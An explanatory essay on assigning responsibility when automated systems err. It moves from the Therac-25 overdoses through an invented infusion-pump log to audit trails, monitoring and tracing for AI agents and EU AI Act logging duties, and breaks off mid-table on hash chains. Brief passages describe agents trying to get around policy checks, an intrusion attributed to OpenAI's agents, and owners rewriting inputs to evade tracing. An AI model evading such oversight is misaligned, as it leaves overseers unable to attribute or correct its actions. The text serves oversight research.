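# Audit trails, status displays and explanations: how responsibility is assigned when automated systems err

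## Responsibility for a machine's error and the evidence it needs

When an automated system harms someone, people have to work out what the system did, what those around it knew and could have done, and who should answer for the harm. Safety investigators, courts and philosophers work on this problem for different purposes but use much the same evidence. An *audit trail* is a time-ordered record of what a system and its users did, kept so that others can reconstruct events later. A *status display* is any light, text, sound or movement that shows the operator the machine's current state. An *explanation* is an account of why the system produced a particular output, from either the system itself or a tool applied to it. The parties involved are usually an *operator*, who is using the system at the time; a *deployer*, the organisation that put it to use; and a *developer*, the organisation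 that built it.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

An early and unusually well-documented case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, sold from late 1982. Clinics in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. The main account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). They pieced it together from lawsuits and regulators' files but could not get AECL's records of the software's development.

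The machine had two modes. For shallow tumours, it sent an electron beam into the tissue, using magnets to spread the beam. For deeper ones, it fired a beam with about a hundred times the current at a target to produce X-rays, which a filter evened out and greatly weakened. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The basic hazard of such a design is that the high-current beam could fire with no target or filter in its path. AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with independent circuits and mechanical interlocks. On the Therac-25, AECL left most of that protection to software.

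On 21 March 1986, at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler, an operator prepared a man for an electron treatment of 180 rads to the upper back. She typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, then moved the cursor up and corrected it. The screen showed her entries as "verified" and then "beam ready", so she turned the beam on. The machine shut down with the message "Malfunction 54" and the label "treatment pause", which indicated a low-priority fault. According to Leveson and Turner, the only explanation of the code in the hospital's documentation was a sheet on the side of the machine that called it "dose input 2". An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose was either too high or too low. The dose display showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 she had requested. Such pauses were routine and had never hurt anyone in her experience, so she pressed "P" to proceed, and the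 machine shut down again with the same message.

The patient had felt something like hot coffee on his back and was getting up to find help when the operator pressed the key. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second. He died five months after the accident.

The fault was one of timing. The machine took about eight seconds to set the magnets that bend the beam, and the routine that set them noticed changes to the prescription only on its first pass. If an operator changed the mode and returned to the command line within those eight seconds, the new entry appeared on the screen and a separate part of the program moved the turntable to match, but the beam's own settings stayed as they had been. The program apparently had no check for the mismatch. Then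 the instruments failed in the worst direction. So dense a beam saturated the ion chambers that measured the dose, and a saturated chamber gives a low reading. (This account of the software comes from AECL's own description to the American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration or FDA, and Leveson and Turner remark that it leaves some questions open.)

AECL at first maintained that none of this could happen. Two of its engineers tested the Tyler machine for a day but could not produce a Malfunction 54, and one of them reportedly said that a Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. They suggested an electrical fault. An independent engineering firm looked for one and found none, and the centre put the machine back into service on 7 April.

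AECL had given a hospital in Yakima, Washington, much the same answer a month before the Tyler accident. A patient's skin there had reddened in stripes, and the staff, who had no better evidence, x-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the pattern. AECL's support supervisor sent them two pages of technical reasons why the damage "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25". The staff had some reason to believe him, because AECL had modified the switches that sensed the turntable's position after an overdose at Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, and claimed this had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude". But AECL never reproduced the Hamilton fault and admitted to the FDA that it could only suspect the cause, so it had dismissed the Yakima injury partly on the basis of a guess.

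On 11 April the same operator at Tyler treated another man, made the same slip and the same correction, and got the same message. This time the intercom worked and she heard him moaning. He died three weeks later. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, took the machine out of service and went through the sequence with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After much effort they made Malfunction 54 appear, and they worked out that it depended on how fast the operator edited the prescription. Only a practised typist would trigger it, and Hager had to practise before he could do so at will. He first measured 804 rads, then realised that his ion chamber had saturated. After adjustments he put the dose above 4,000. An AECL engineer telephoned the next day to say that he could not reproduce the error. Hager told him to make the edits quickly, and AECL then measured 25,000 rads.

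All this rested on one person's memory, because the machine kept no record of what it had delivered. At Kennestone, in Marietta, Georgia, the site of the first overdose, even the feature that printed the treatment prescription was off. In March 1987 users asked AECL for a hard-copy audit trail, and its quality assurance manager replied that the computer had too little memory for one and that users could not have the source code either. Leveson and Turner explain that without a record of the machine's internal state, an investigator cannot tell whether a sensor gave a wrong reading, the software issued a wrong command, or a moving part failed briefly on its own. This is how a switch came to be blamed at Hamilton. A trail that stored only the delivered dose would not have helped much at Tyler, since it would have preserved the false reading of 6 units. The useful entries would have been the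 turntable's position and the beam's settings.

### Kinds and conditions of responsibility

Responsibility for the deaths at Tyler can mean at least four different things. *Causal responsibility* belongs to anyone or anything that contributed to the harm. *Role responsibility* is the set of duties that come with a position, such as a physicist's duty to check a machine's calibration. *Moral responsibility* concerns whether someone deserves blame, or at least owes an answer, for what happened. *Legal responsibility* is whatever penalty or obligation the law imposes for the event, most often a duty to pay compensation.

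The causes of the Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler, Texas, included the operator's keystrokes, the programmer's timing error, the decision to omit hardware interlocks, and the saturated ion chambers. A Therac-20 at the University of Chicago had contained the same programming error for as long as the clinic had owned it. There the error only blew fuses when students edited prescriptions in odd ways, because the hardware stopped the beam. Leveson and Turner therefore object to earlier accounts that named a software error as the cause and stopped there. They object equally to "human error", because the label fits nearly every factor in nearly every accident.

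Role responsibility depends partly on written rules. American regulations at the time required manufacturers and importers to report deaths and serious injuries from medical devices, but hospitals had no such duty until Congress amended the law in 1990. A hospital that did not report a burn was therefore within its legal role, whether or not its silence was morally acceptable. Legal responsibility can also be settled without any finding of fault. The Kennestone patient sued the hospital and AECL, but the parties settled out of court and no judge ruled on who had done what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that considering only who must compensate whom overlooks other aspects of responsibility, including who should have to account for what happened.

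Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, which go back to Aristotle's discussion of voluntary action. The first is *control*, meaning that the person could have acted otherwise and that doing so would have made a difference. The second is *knowledge*, meaning that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what was likely to follow. The second condition includes "should have known" because ignorance excuses only people who are not to blame for it.

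The operator at Tyler had control only in the limited sense that nobody forced her to press "P". She almost completely failed to meet the knowledge condition, because the screen showed an underdose and a minor pause. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her instructors had spoken of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose virtually impossible, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. It is fair to argue that a careful person would not have continued without seeing or hearing the patient, but this criticism applies at least as much to the hospital, which had let both the video and audio monitors go out of use.

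AECL had control, since it designed the machine and decided which protections to leave out, but it is harder to establish what it knew. The Kennestone physicist had telephoned to ask whether the beam could come on without the magnets spreading it. The Hamilton overdose followed within weeks, the Georgia lawsuit in November 1985, and the letter from Yakima in January. AECL's quality control manager also testified that staff had twice found a "cursor up" problem in the machine's service mode during 1985 and thought they had fixed it; nobody can now establish whether it was connected with Tyler. Yet Hager claims that AECL's people told him after the first Tyler accident that they knew of no overexposures, which Leveson and Turner rightly call odd. FDA investigators thought that the company had no mechanism for following up accident reports, so some of those who reassured Hager may not have known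 what their colleagues knew. That would partly excuse them as individuals, but not the company, whose role included having such a mechanism.

The audit trail shows what was done, which helps establish causal responsibility and who had control at each moment. The status display helps establish what the operator could have known. The explanation of why the machine acted helps establish whether the developer could have foreseen the failure and whether the operator had any reason to distrust the output. At Tyler, the only explanation available was "dose input 2", which gave the operator no such reason.

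The kinds of evidence also depend on each other. A display is good evidence of what an operator knew only if someone can establish afterwards what it showed. In the last of the overdoses, at Yakima in January 1987, the operator recalled that the machine had paused with a message, but he was unclear about it, and the message "may have disappeared quickly". No one can now establish what he could have known when he pressed "proceed".

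### Monitoring, control and logging

AECL trusted its software enough to leave it out of the machine's safety analysis in 1983. In 2007, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, described a related tendency among designers who call their systems autonomous. He argued that the word suggests high reliability, and that designers who assume high reliability may give operators less feedback, inhibit human control, and fail to record performance for people to review. This combination is worrying because moral responsibility depends on knowledge and control. Operators with less feedback and fewer controls know less and can do less, and without a record it is hard to show afterwards that they lacked either knowledge or control.

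His remedy has three parts. *Monitoring* shows users the system's current state and activities. This is easy for simple information such as battery charge, but a system with many moving parts may need elaborate visual displays. *Control* gives operators ways to intervene, from shutting the system down to changing its goals in mid-operation, and requires them to understand the situation well enough to foresee the effects. *Logging*, modelled on flight recorders, lets operators review a single operation, maintainers trace a malfunction to its cause, and developers of the next version compare hundreds of sessions. He also reminds designers, programmers and operators that they are legally liable for their systems, though contracts and licences may limit that liability.

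Shneiderman offered his claim about the word "autonomous" as an opinion and did not survey how often designers behave as he feared, so it is best read as a plausible hypothesis. He later gave an example that fits it in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020). The example is MCAS, the automatic flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed. On his reading, the designers believed that the system could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to override it. In *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he calls for the equivalent of a flight data recorder in every robot and insists that people who depend on automation, "not the machines, are responsible".

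That last claim is a moral position, and no amount of logging could establish it. Logging also has a practical limit. Looking back after three decades, Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, notes that audit trails have become common, but that industries such as aviation now collect so much data that problems are hard to detect until after a serious event. This weakens logging as a means of prevention more than as a source of evidence about responsibility, because an investigator examines the data after the event and knows roughly which minutes to look at.

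### Barriers to accountability

Better evidence does not lead to accountability by itself. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that handing important tasks to computers was eroding accountability, and she named four barriers to it. She and her colleagues restated these barriers in 2022 (Cooper, Laufer et al.).

The first is the problem of *many hands*. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to attribute moral responsibility for it to any of them. A single programmer wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, but he built on code from two earlier machines, some of which AECL's former French partner had written. The quality assurance manager was apparently unaware that the software included routines from the Therac-20. Regulators let the machine onto the market, and hospitals ran it. An audit trail can separate some of these contributions, at least those that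 people made while the machine was running, but it does not cover a design meeting held ten years earlier.

*Bugs* are the second barrier. Developers may deny responsibility on the ground that software errors are unavoidable. Leveson and Turner agree that there is always another bug, but they draw the opposite conclusion. If some error is certain to remain, a developer who lets a single software error become lethal has made a choice, and can be held responsible for it even if nobody could have predicted the particular error.

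Nissenbaum's third barrier is the *computer as scapegoat*, the habit of blaming the machine as if it were a moral actor. Everyday language makes this easy. Even Leveson and Turner write that the Therac-25's software "lied" to its operators, though they put the word in quotation marks and spend most of their article on the people and organisations behind it.

The fourth barrier, *ownership without liability*, describes an industry that claims ownership of its software but denies responsibility for what the software does. AECL fits this only in part, since it faced lawsuits and settled them. But it also claimed proprietary rights in the design and refused to show users the source code, so the injured patients' hospitals depended on AECL to explain its own fault. Better logging does not remove this barrier, because the problem is lack of access.

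A *responsibility gap* arises when a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the usual conditions of responsibility. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for harms caused by learning machines, whose makers may be unable to predict their behaviour and whose operators may be unable to control it. Scholars disagree about whether such gaps exist and whether good records would close them.

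Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for an operator who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a collision, the operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame. In Leveson and Turner's account, the Tyler operator was not blamed, perhaps because her memory had helped to find the fault. But Leveson describes later radiotherapy accidents in which operators were blamed even though they could not see the error messages or could not react to them.

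## What an audit trail must record

AECL said in 1987 that computer memory was an obstacle to keeping an audit trail. It no longer is, and the harder problem is choosing what to store. A log with millions of lines can still omit the fact that would show whether the operator, the deployer or the developer should answer for a harm.

### The fields of a record

Most of what an investigator needs to know about an event fits into ten fields.

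| Field | What it holds | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The person, program or device that acted | Who contributed to the harm |
| Authority | The order, role or permission behind the action | Whose decision it was, and who had which duties |
| Time | When it happened, and by which clock | The order of events, and whether anyone had time to intervene |
| Software version | The exact program and configuration running | Whether someone had changed how the machine behaves |
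| Input | What the machine received from a person or sensor | Whether the operator asked for what happened |
| Machine state | Mode, units and settings at that moment | How the machine would treat that input |
| Display | What the operator could see and hear | What the operator knew or should have known |
| Output | What the machine did or commanded | Whether the machine followed its settings |
| Human response | A confirmation, an override or no action | Whether a person had a chance to stop the event |
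| Effect | What happened in the world | Whether there was harm, and how much |

Actor and authority are easy to confuse. When a nurse starts an infusion on a doctor's order, the nurse is the actor and the order is her authority. If the order was wrong and the log omits it, the log shows only that she gave the drug. The actor field may also fail to identify who acted, because a login identifies an account, and colleagues on a busy ward may share one.

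An audit trail should record the machine's state separately from what the display showed, because the two can differ, as they did at Tyler. The machine also measured the dose incorrectly there, so the record of the machine's effect should come from an instrument that does not share the machine's faults, if one is available.

### An infusion pump with a changed unit

The following case is invented. An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, and the pumps on one ward have always taken that rate in millilitres per hour (mL/h). The vendor then installs an update that changes the default unit to milligrams per hour (mg/h). A nurse has an order to give an opioid painkiller at 5 mL/h. She types 5, and the screen shows "5" without a unit. A "check dose" alert appears, and she confirms.

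The solution contains 0.5 mg of the drug per millilitre, so the nurse intended 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 mg/h. The pump takes her entry as 5 mg/h. To deliver that much it has to run at 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 mL/h, twice what she intended. A full log would look like this:

| Row | Time | Recorded by | Actor and authority | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:52:10 | Vendor's update server | Vendor, under its maintenance contract | Pump moves from version 4.1 to 4.2; default unit changes from mL/h to mg/h |
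| 2 | 09:14:02 | Pump | Nurse, on a doctor's order for 5 mL/h | Logs in; pump is in version 4.2, unit mg/h, concentration 0.5 mg/mL |
| 3 | 09:14:06 | Pump | Nurse | Types 5 |
| 4 | 09:14:06 | Pump | Pump | Screen shows "5", no unit |
| 5 | 09:14:07 | Pump | Pump | Alert: "check dose" |
| 6 | 09:14:09 | Pump | Nurse | Presses "confirm" |
| 7 | 09:14:10 | Pump | Pump | Delivers 10 mL/h |
| 8 | 10:31:40 | Bedside monitor | Monitor | Patient's breathing rate falls below the alarm limit |

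On this evidence, the nurse followed her order and typed the number that had always been correct. The vendor had changed the unit twenty-two minutes earlier, and the screen did not show the change. The log does not rule out some fault on her part, since a very careful nurse might have noticed the missing unit or recalculated the dose after the alert. But most of the remaining questions are for the vendor and for the hospital, which let the change reach the ward without a warning.

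Now take out rows 1 and 4.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Nurse logs in with an order for 5 mL/h; pump is in version 4.2, unit mg/h, concentration 0.5 mg/mL |
| 09:14:06 | Nurse types 5 |
| 09:14:07 | Alert: "check dose" |
| 09:14:09 | Nurse presses "confirm" |
| 09:14:10 | Pump delivers 10 mL/h |
| 10:31:40 | Patient's breathing rate falls below the alarm limit |

The remaining rows are all true, yet anyone who reads them will blame the nurse. She had an order in one unit, entered it into a pump that was using another, and dismissed a warning in two seconds. The entry for the pump's unit makes her look worse, because readers will assume that the screen displayed it. "Version 4.2" means little to a reader who does not know that the pump was running 4.1 an hour before. The log can mislead in this way without any tampering, because the update row is on another company's server and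 a pump may not store what its screen showed.

The full log also depends on three clocks. If the update server's clock ran thirty minutes fast, it would date the update 09:22:10, after the nurse had confirmed the dose. The log would then show the pump already in mg/h before the update, and an investigator might conclude that the nurse had chosen the unit herself. The order of rows 2 to 7 is reliable because one clock stamped them all. The infusion and the patient's slower breathing are over an hour apart, so an error of a minute there would not matter. Clocks must agree more closely when events are closer together. Devices used on the same patient should at least synchronise to a common reference and log any known offset.

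### The missing-field rule

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) states a general rule that covers the nurse's case. The paper is about AI agents, programs in which a language model decides which tools to use and can therefore send emails, delete files or make payments. It examines when a record is good enough to check a *structural policy*, a rule that a machine could apply mechanically, such as "this tool requires the user's prior approval". The check can show that the system complied, that it violated the policy, or that the record is insufficient to decide.

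Deciding a policy π requires every field in a set *F*π. Let *S*π be the steps whose records could help to decide π, and assume there is at least one. If some field in *F*π is missing from the record of every step in *S*π, then π is undecidable, however much other data the trail contains.

Suppose the hospital has a rule that a pump may accept a rate only while its screen shows the unit. The log must then record the rate entry and what the screen showed. Here the log shows a violation, but if row 4 were missing, nobody could tell from the log whether the pump had complied, even if it recorded every keystroke.

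Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result, and it does follow almost directly from the word "required". But the screen would not be strictly required if the hospital also demanded that two nurses confirm every opioid rate, because the log would then show a violation of the combined rule whatever the screen displayed. An investigator can also sometimes recover a missing field from another one. Row 2 gives the software version, so someone could install version 4.2 on a spare pump, type 5 and look at the screen. The version takes little effort to record and can help recover details nobody thought to log, at least while the vendor still supplies the old version and the fault, unlike the one at Tyler, does not depend on timing.

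In practice, people seldom leave such a question undecided, because a gap in a log is hard to see. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of coverage cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded, and they suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. If a pump recorded "screen contents not stored", someone reading the shortened log would at least know that something was missing.

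### Five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), where *s* is the action examined, *c* its context, *ν* the finding of compliance or violation, *r* the responsible component or chain of components, and *σ* the guarantee that protects the record. Each element depends on a different property of the system, which gives five dimensions.

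| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases in the record; amount of activity in the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of policies that the record can decide; delay between violation and finding |
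| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain; average length of chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Strength of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify it |

The measures come in pairs because a single number can hide a failure. A log may record every database call but omit the queries and answers, so it covers all the actions but nobody could reconstruct any of them from it. Likewise, a log that covers 90 per cent of the phases may be missing one step or a thousand.

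Context matters most when something went wrong before the final action. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads customer records and sends an email. The log records both actions, but not that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a modified version. Without a record of those events, an auditor cannot tell a normal run from an attempt to get around the rules.

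A run is auditable if its scores reach thresholds that suit the deployment, but Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on where to set them. The pump example shows how an average can mislead. If each of the eight rows counts as one relevant action, the shortened log still covers six of them, or 75 per cent. But if the hospital's only policy is the rule about the unit, the share of policies that an auditor can decide from the log is zero.

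None of the five dimensions covers what a human in the process could see. The paper's formal model describes each step by its type, input, output, time and context, and context includes whether someone approved the step. An approval entry shows that someone approved, but not what they saw. Whoever approved the modified email could be in the nurse's position if the approval screen left out the recipient or the attachment. A policy can still require a record of what was displayed, if its writer thinks to include it.

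"Responsibility" also has a narrow meaning here, since the element *r* records only which components took part in an action and the order in which each called the next. This covers causal responsibility and part of the authority field, but blame has to be determined from other evidence.

### Evidence from current agents

Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of measurements, all made, as they acknowledge, with their own group's tools. To show that the problem is real, they scanned the code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, without running it. The scanner reported 617 security problems and classed 269 as critical. About 64 per cent concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model.

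These are security faults, and linking them to poor records requires an inference. A system that does not check what reaches its tools is plausibly also unlikely to keep trustworthy evidence of what they did. The figure of 617 calls for caution, because only 134 of the findings fell into the scanner's highest tier of confidence. When the group ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automated triage classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its plugins by design.

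A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. It also records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 23.1 at the 99th percentile, whereas a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. This is good evidence that detailed logging need not slow an agent down much, although the timing excludes the minutes a reviewer may spend on a held call. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had assembled and raised false alarms on 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls, but 48 curated attacks are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who adapts.

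The group also tested what an auditor can recover when the usual logs are gone. Their method uses a secret key to slightly bias the words each agent chooses. An auditor who holds the keys can use these biases to estimate which agent wrote each passage of the final text. In teams of four to six agents, arranged as a chain, a star or a tree, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. The passages it recovered overlapped with the true ones by 81 to 84 per cent.

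The results were much weaker in a separate stress test that removed all agent identifiers. The method attributed 21.5 to 24.5 per cent correctly, against 0 to 4.2 per cent for competing methods. Nian and colleagues call this "non-trivial", but a random guess among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25 per cent of the time. The result is therefore impressive only if the test used a stricter measure than plain accuracy. The competing methods scored far below chance, which suggests that it did.

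Recovery of this kind depends on a second log hidden in the text, which someone has to install before anything goes wrong. It cannot restore a tool's arguments or the contents of a screen. The researchers say it also cannot check policies or repair altered records, and they tested it only against accidental damage. They have not yet audited a deployed system across all five dimensions.

### The chain from user to service

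An instruction to an AI agent may pass from the user to the agent, then to a *skill* (an add-on that tells the agent how to do some task), to a tool, and finally to an outside service, possibly with a human approval along the way. Nian and colleagues describe an agent A that delegates a task to agent B. B picks a skill written by a third party, the skill calls an external service, and the service returns sensitive data, but the log records only that B made the call.

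For each step, they define the responsibility chain as the sequence from the immediate executor back to the person or organisation that started it, and they count attribution as complete only if the whole chain is preserved. Runtime tools, including Aegis, record the executor's end of the chain more reliably than the originator's. The shortened pump log had the same bias, as it named the person closest to the harm but omitted the company that had changed the unit. When several agents influence one another, a chain is not enough, and the auditor has to reconstruct the network of influences that led to the action.

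In 2025 Tobin South and co-authors proposed that each request carry a signed token stating who authorised the agent and what it may do. Nian and colleagues reply that such a token covers only the moment of authorisation, so a log still has to show what the agent did afterwards, including its retries and anything it passed on to others. Some products already sign their traffic. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, attaches a cryptographic signature to its web requests so that a website can verify that they came from that agent. The signature doesn't identify who gave the agent its instructions, so the log needs a separate field for that. The actor field is harder to fill when a program creates short-lived agents for single tasks and then deletes them. Unless the log also records what created each agent, no one will be able to trace the actor it names.

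### Records of decisions before the event

Row 1 of the pump's log shows that the vendor changed the default unit. It does not show who at the vendor approved the change, which tests they ran, or whether anyone objected. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a trail that includes such decisions. For a language model, the trail covers the collection of training data, the choice of a base model, its adaptation, evaluation and deployment, and monitoring and incidents afterwards.

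The core fields for every event are an identifier, the time, the system, the actor, the type of event, and the model, dataset and deployment concerned. A free-form field holds details, and a hash (a digital fingerprint) links each event to the previous one. Because identifiers stay the same throughout, an investigator can find all the recorded events for one deployment and put them in order.

Unusually, the trail also records human decisions as events. An *approval* authorises something, such as a release. A *risk waiver* permits a departure from the normal controls for a limited time or purpose. An *attestation* is a formal statement, for instance that an evaluation was complete. Each entry records who made the decision, the reason, the scope and any conditions. A stricter version could require an approval before any deployment, so that an auditor could detect a missing approval as a violation.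 If the pump's vendor had kept such a trail, it might have contained a waiver that let the update skip a test with nurses, with a manager's name and reason.

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate what a trail must record with an invented clinical assistant that drafts visit notes and follow-up plans. Several months after introducing it, a hospital notices delays in following up abnormal test results, many of them in cases where the clinician had used the assistant. Reviewers then need to know which version and prompt templates were active at each visit, how often clinicians accepted drafts with few edits, and who approved expanding use beyond the first users. The trail would contain much of this, though the reviewers would still have to read the patients' charts. Ojewale and colleagues state that a trail shows the order of events but not their causes. A test missed the day after a prompt change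 may be unrelated to that change.

A small open-source library was built to show that such audit trails are workable, but later research will have to find out how auditors and regulators would use them. A manager who must give a reason for a waiver may well type something meaningless. To protect users' privacy, the library can store a fingerprint of each request and response instead of the text. The fingerprint can confirm that a given text is the one the system produced, but if nobody kept the text, the record can't show what the output was. The core fields don't include what a user saw, so anyone who recorded it would have to put it under "details".

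Nian and colleagues object that this framework tracks a model's life cycle rather than an agent's run. It records events such as the start of fine-tuning and the completion of a deployment, but not retries, handoffs between agents, or an agent's choice of tools. An investigator would want both kinds of record, because the pump's overdose would not have happened without both the vendor's decision and the nurse's keystroke.

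### Tracing an agent to its owner

These schemes depend on the investigator knowing whose logs to open, and someone harmed by an AI agent on the internet may not know. The victim sees messages, network traffic or damage, while the company that hosts the underlying model logs every call and the account behind it. Neither can match its evidence to the other's. In the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company detected the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed odd behaviour in one of its own evaluations. Nobody established that OpenAI's agents were responsible until the two investigations connected.

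Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, recount this case and propose a way to join the two halves. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive signal where the agent will read it and notes the time. It then asks model vendors to search their logs for the signal within a window around that time, kept narrow but wide enough to allow for queuing delays and clock differences. A vendor that finds a match can identify the account without showing the authorised body unrelated users' conversations.

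If the agent's owner is not trying to hide, the signal can be a made-up reference number. In the team's tests with conversations and hacking exercises, a text search found every such number that had reached the model. The weak point was the software that summarises web pages before the model reads them, which sometimes dropped the number. Each of the most visible kinds of number still got through more than 60 per cent of the time.

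An owner who wants to hide can rewrite everything the agent reads, which destroys an exact code. For that case, Chocron and colleagues use combinations of ordinary properties, such as a caller's mood and topic, or a web page's purpose and layout. The investigator secretly picks *k* properties from a larger list, and the vendor reports any session that contains at least *m* of them. With *k* = 5, the method matched 96.4 per cent of marked conversations and 1.5 per cent of unmarked ones (*m* = 3). The corresponding rates were 96.9 and 10.6 per cent for web pages (*m* = 4), and 96.4 and 3.6 per cent for hacking sessions (*m* = 4).

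If a vendor had 100,000 conversations active in the window, an error rate of 1.5 per cent would produce 1,500 false matches. A stricter setting (*k* = 9, *m* = 6) lowers the rate to 0.2 per cent, or 200 conversations, but finds only 79 per cent of the marked ones. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a ranked list for people to review. When an owner who knew the full list of properties rewrote each one, detection in conversations fell from 96.4 to 19.2 per cent at *k* = 5. In a separate test with *k* = 9, detection stayed at 84.7 per cent after rewriting, which also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers the agent might need.

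These tests used synthetic conversations, and the false-match rate for hacking sessions comes from only 150 of them. The method does not work on models that people run on their own computers, and it relies on vendors to keep logs and cooperate. The investigator must usually also reach the agent again after the harm, although an unusual passage from the original exchange could serve as the search term instead. A match leads to an account, whose owner may be careless, a criminal or the victim of a stolen password.

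### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act makes some of this record-keeping compulsory. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after its sale, and monitoring its operation. Article 19 requires providers (roughly, developers) to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, who must also monitor the system and report serious incidents.

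Under amendments made in 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, including medical devices. They might not apply to the invented pump at all, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a pump that only converts units hardly does that.

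For a pump that did qualify, Article 12 would plausibly require a record of the update, because the update could count as a substantial modification. It does not clearly require a record of what the screen showed. The article states what the records are for but not which data they must contain, except for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those systems must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result, but the list does not include what those people saw.

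*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody properly exercised.

Because the parties must keep logs only "as far as they control them", the records in a case like the pump's could also be split. The vendor would hold the row about the update and the hospital would hold the rows about the nurse, and these articles do not require anyone to combine them. The six-month minimum is also short. In the clinical example, the delays came to light only several months after the assistant was introduced, when a hospital that kept logs for the minimum period might be about to delete its earliest ones.

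A technical standard, ISO/IEC 24970, may settle some of the open questions about what logs must contain. It sets out requirements for event logging in AI systems and a model of the information to store. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, lists it as a final draft, the last stage before publication. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, already numbers it ISO/IEC 24970:2026 and lists a final draft of the European version, which is linked to the AI Act. The standards distributor iTeh's page, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, gave June 2027 as the European version's planned publication date, less than six months before the first of the logging duties applies.

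## Keeping the record trustworthy

After an accident, the people who keep a log often have something to lose from it. In the invented infusion pump example, the log entry about the changed unit embarrasses the vendor, who holds the only copy. A *tamper-evident* record lets others detect later changes, though it may not prevent them. Cryptographers know how to build such records efficiently. But detecting later changes is not enough when a record is false from the start and one party controls access to it, as with the British Post Office's Horizon system.

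### Hashes and hash chains

A *cryptographic hash function* turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called its *hash*. SHA-256, a widely used example, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the input is one word or a year of hospital records. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone who noted a file's hash in March can recalculate it in June, and if the two hashes differ, the file has changed.

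Hashing each row of a log separately would achieve little, because whoever edits a row can recalculate its hash. A *hash chain* makes this harder by including the previous row's hash in the calculation:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the text of row *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous row, and ‖ means joining the two end to end. The first row has no predecessor, so the designer picks a fixed starting value. Every hash depends on all the earlier rows.

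Suppose the hospital collects the eight rows of the pump's log into one chain, and someone later edits row 4 so that the screen appears to have shown the unit. The hashes below are made up and only four characters long.

| Row | Entry | Hash stored in the log | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vendor's update changes default unit to mg/h | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Nurse logs in | a94d | a94d |
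| 3 | Nurse types 5 | 03f8 | 03f8 |
| 4 | Screen shows "5", no unit (edited to "5 mg/h") | e6b2 | **4d19** |
| 5 | Alert: "check dose" | 58c0 | **c802** |
| 6 | Nurse presses "confirm" | 1fd7 | **77e4** |
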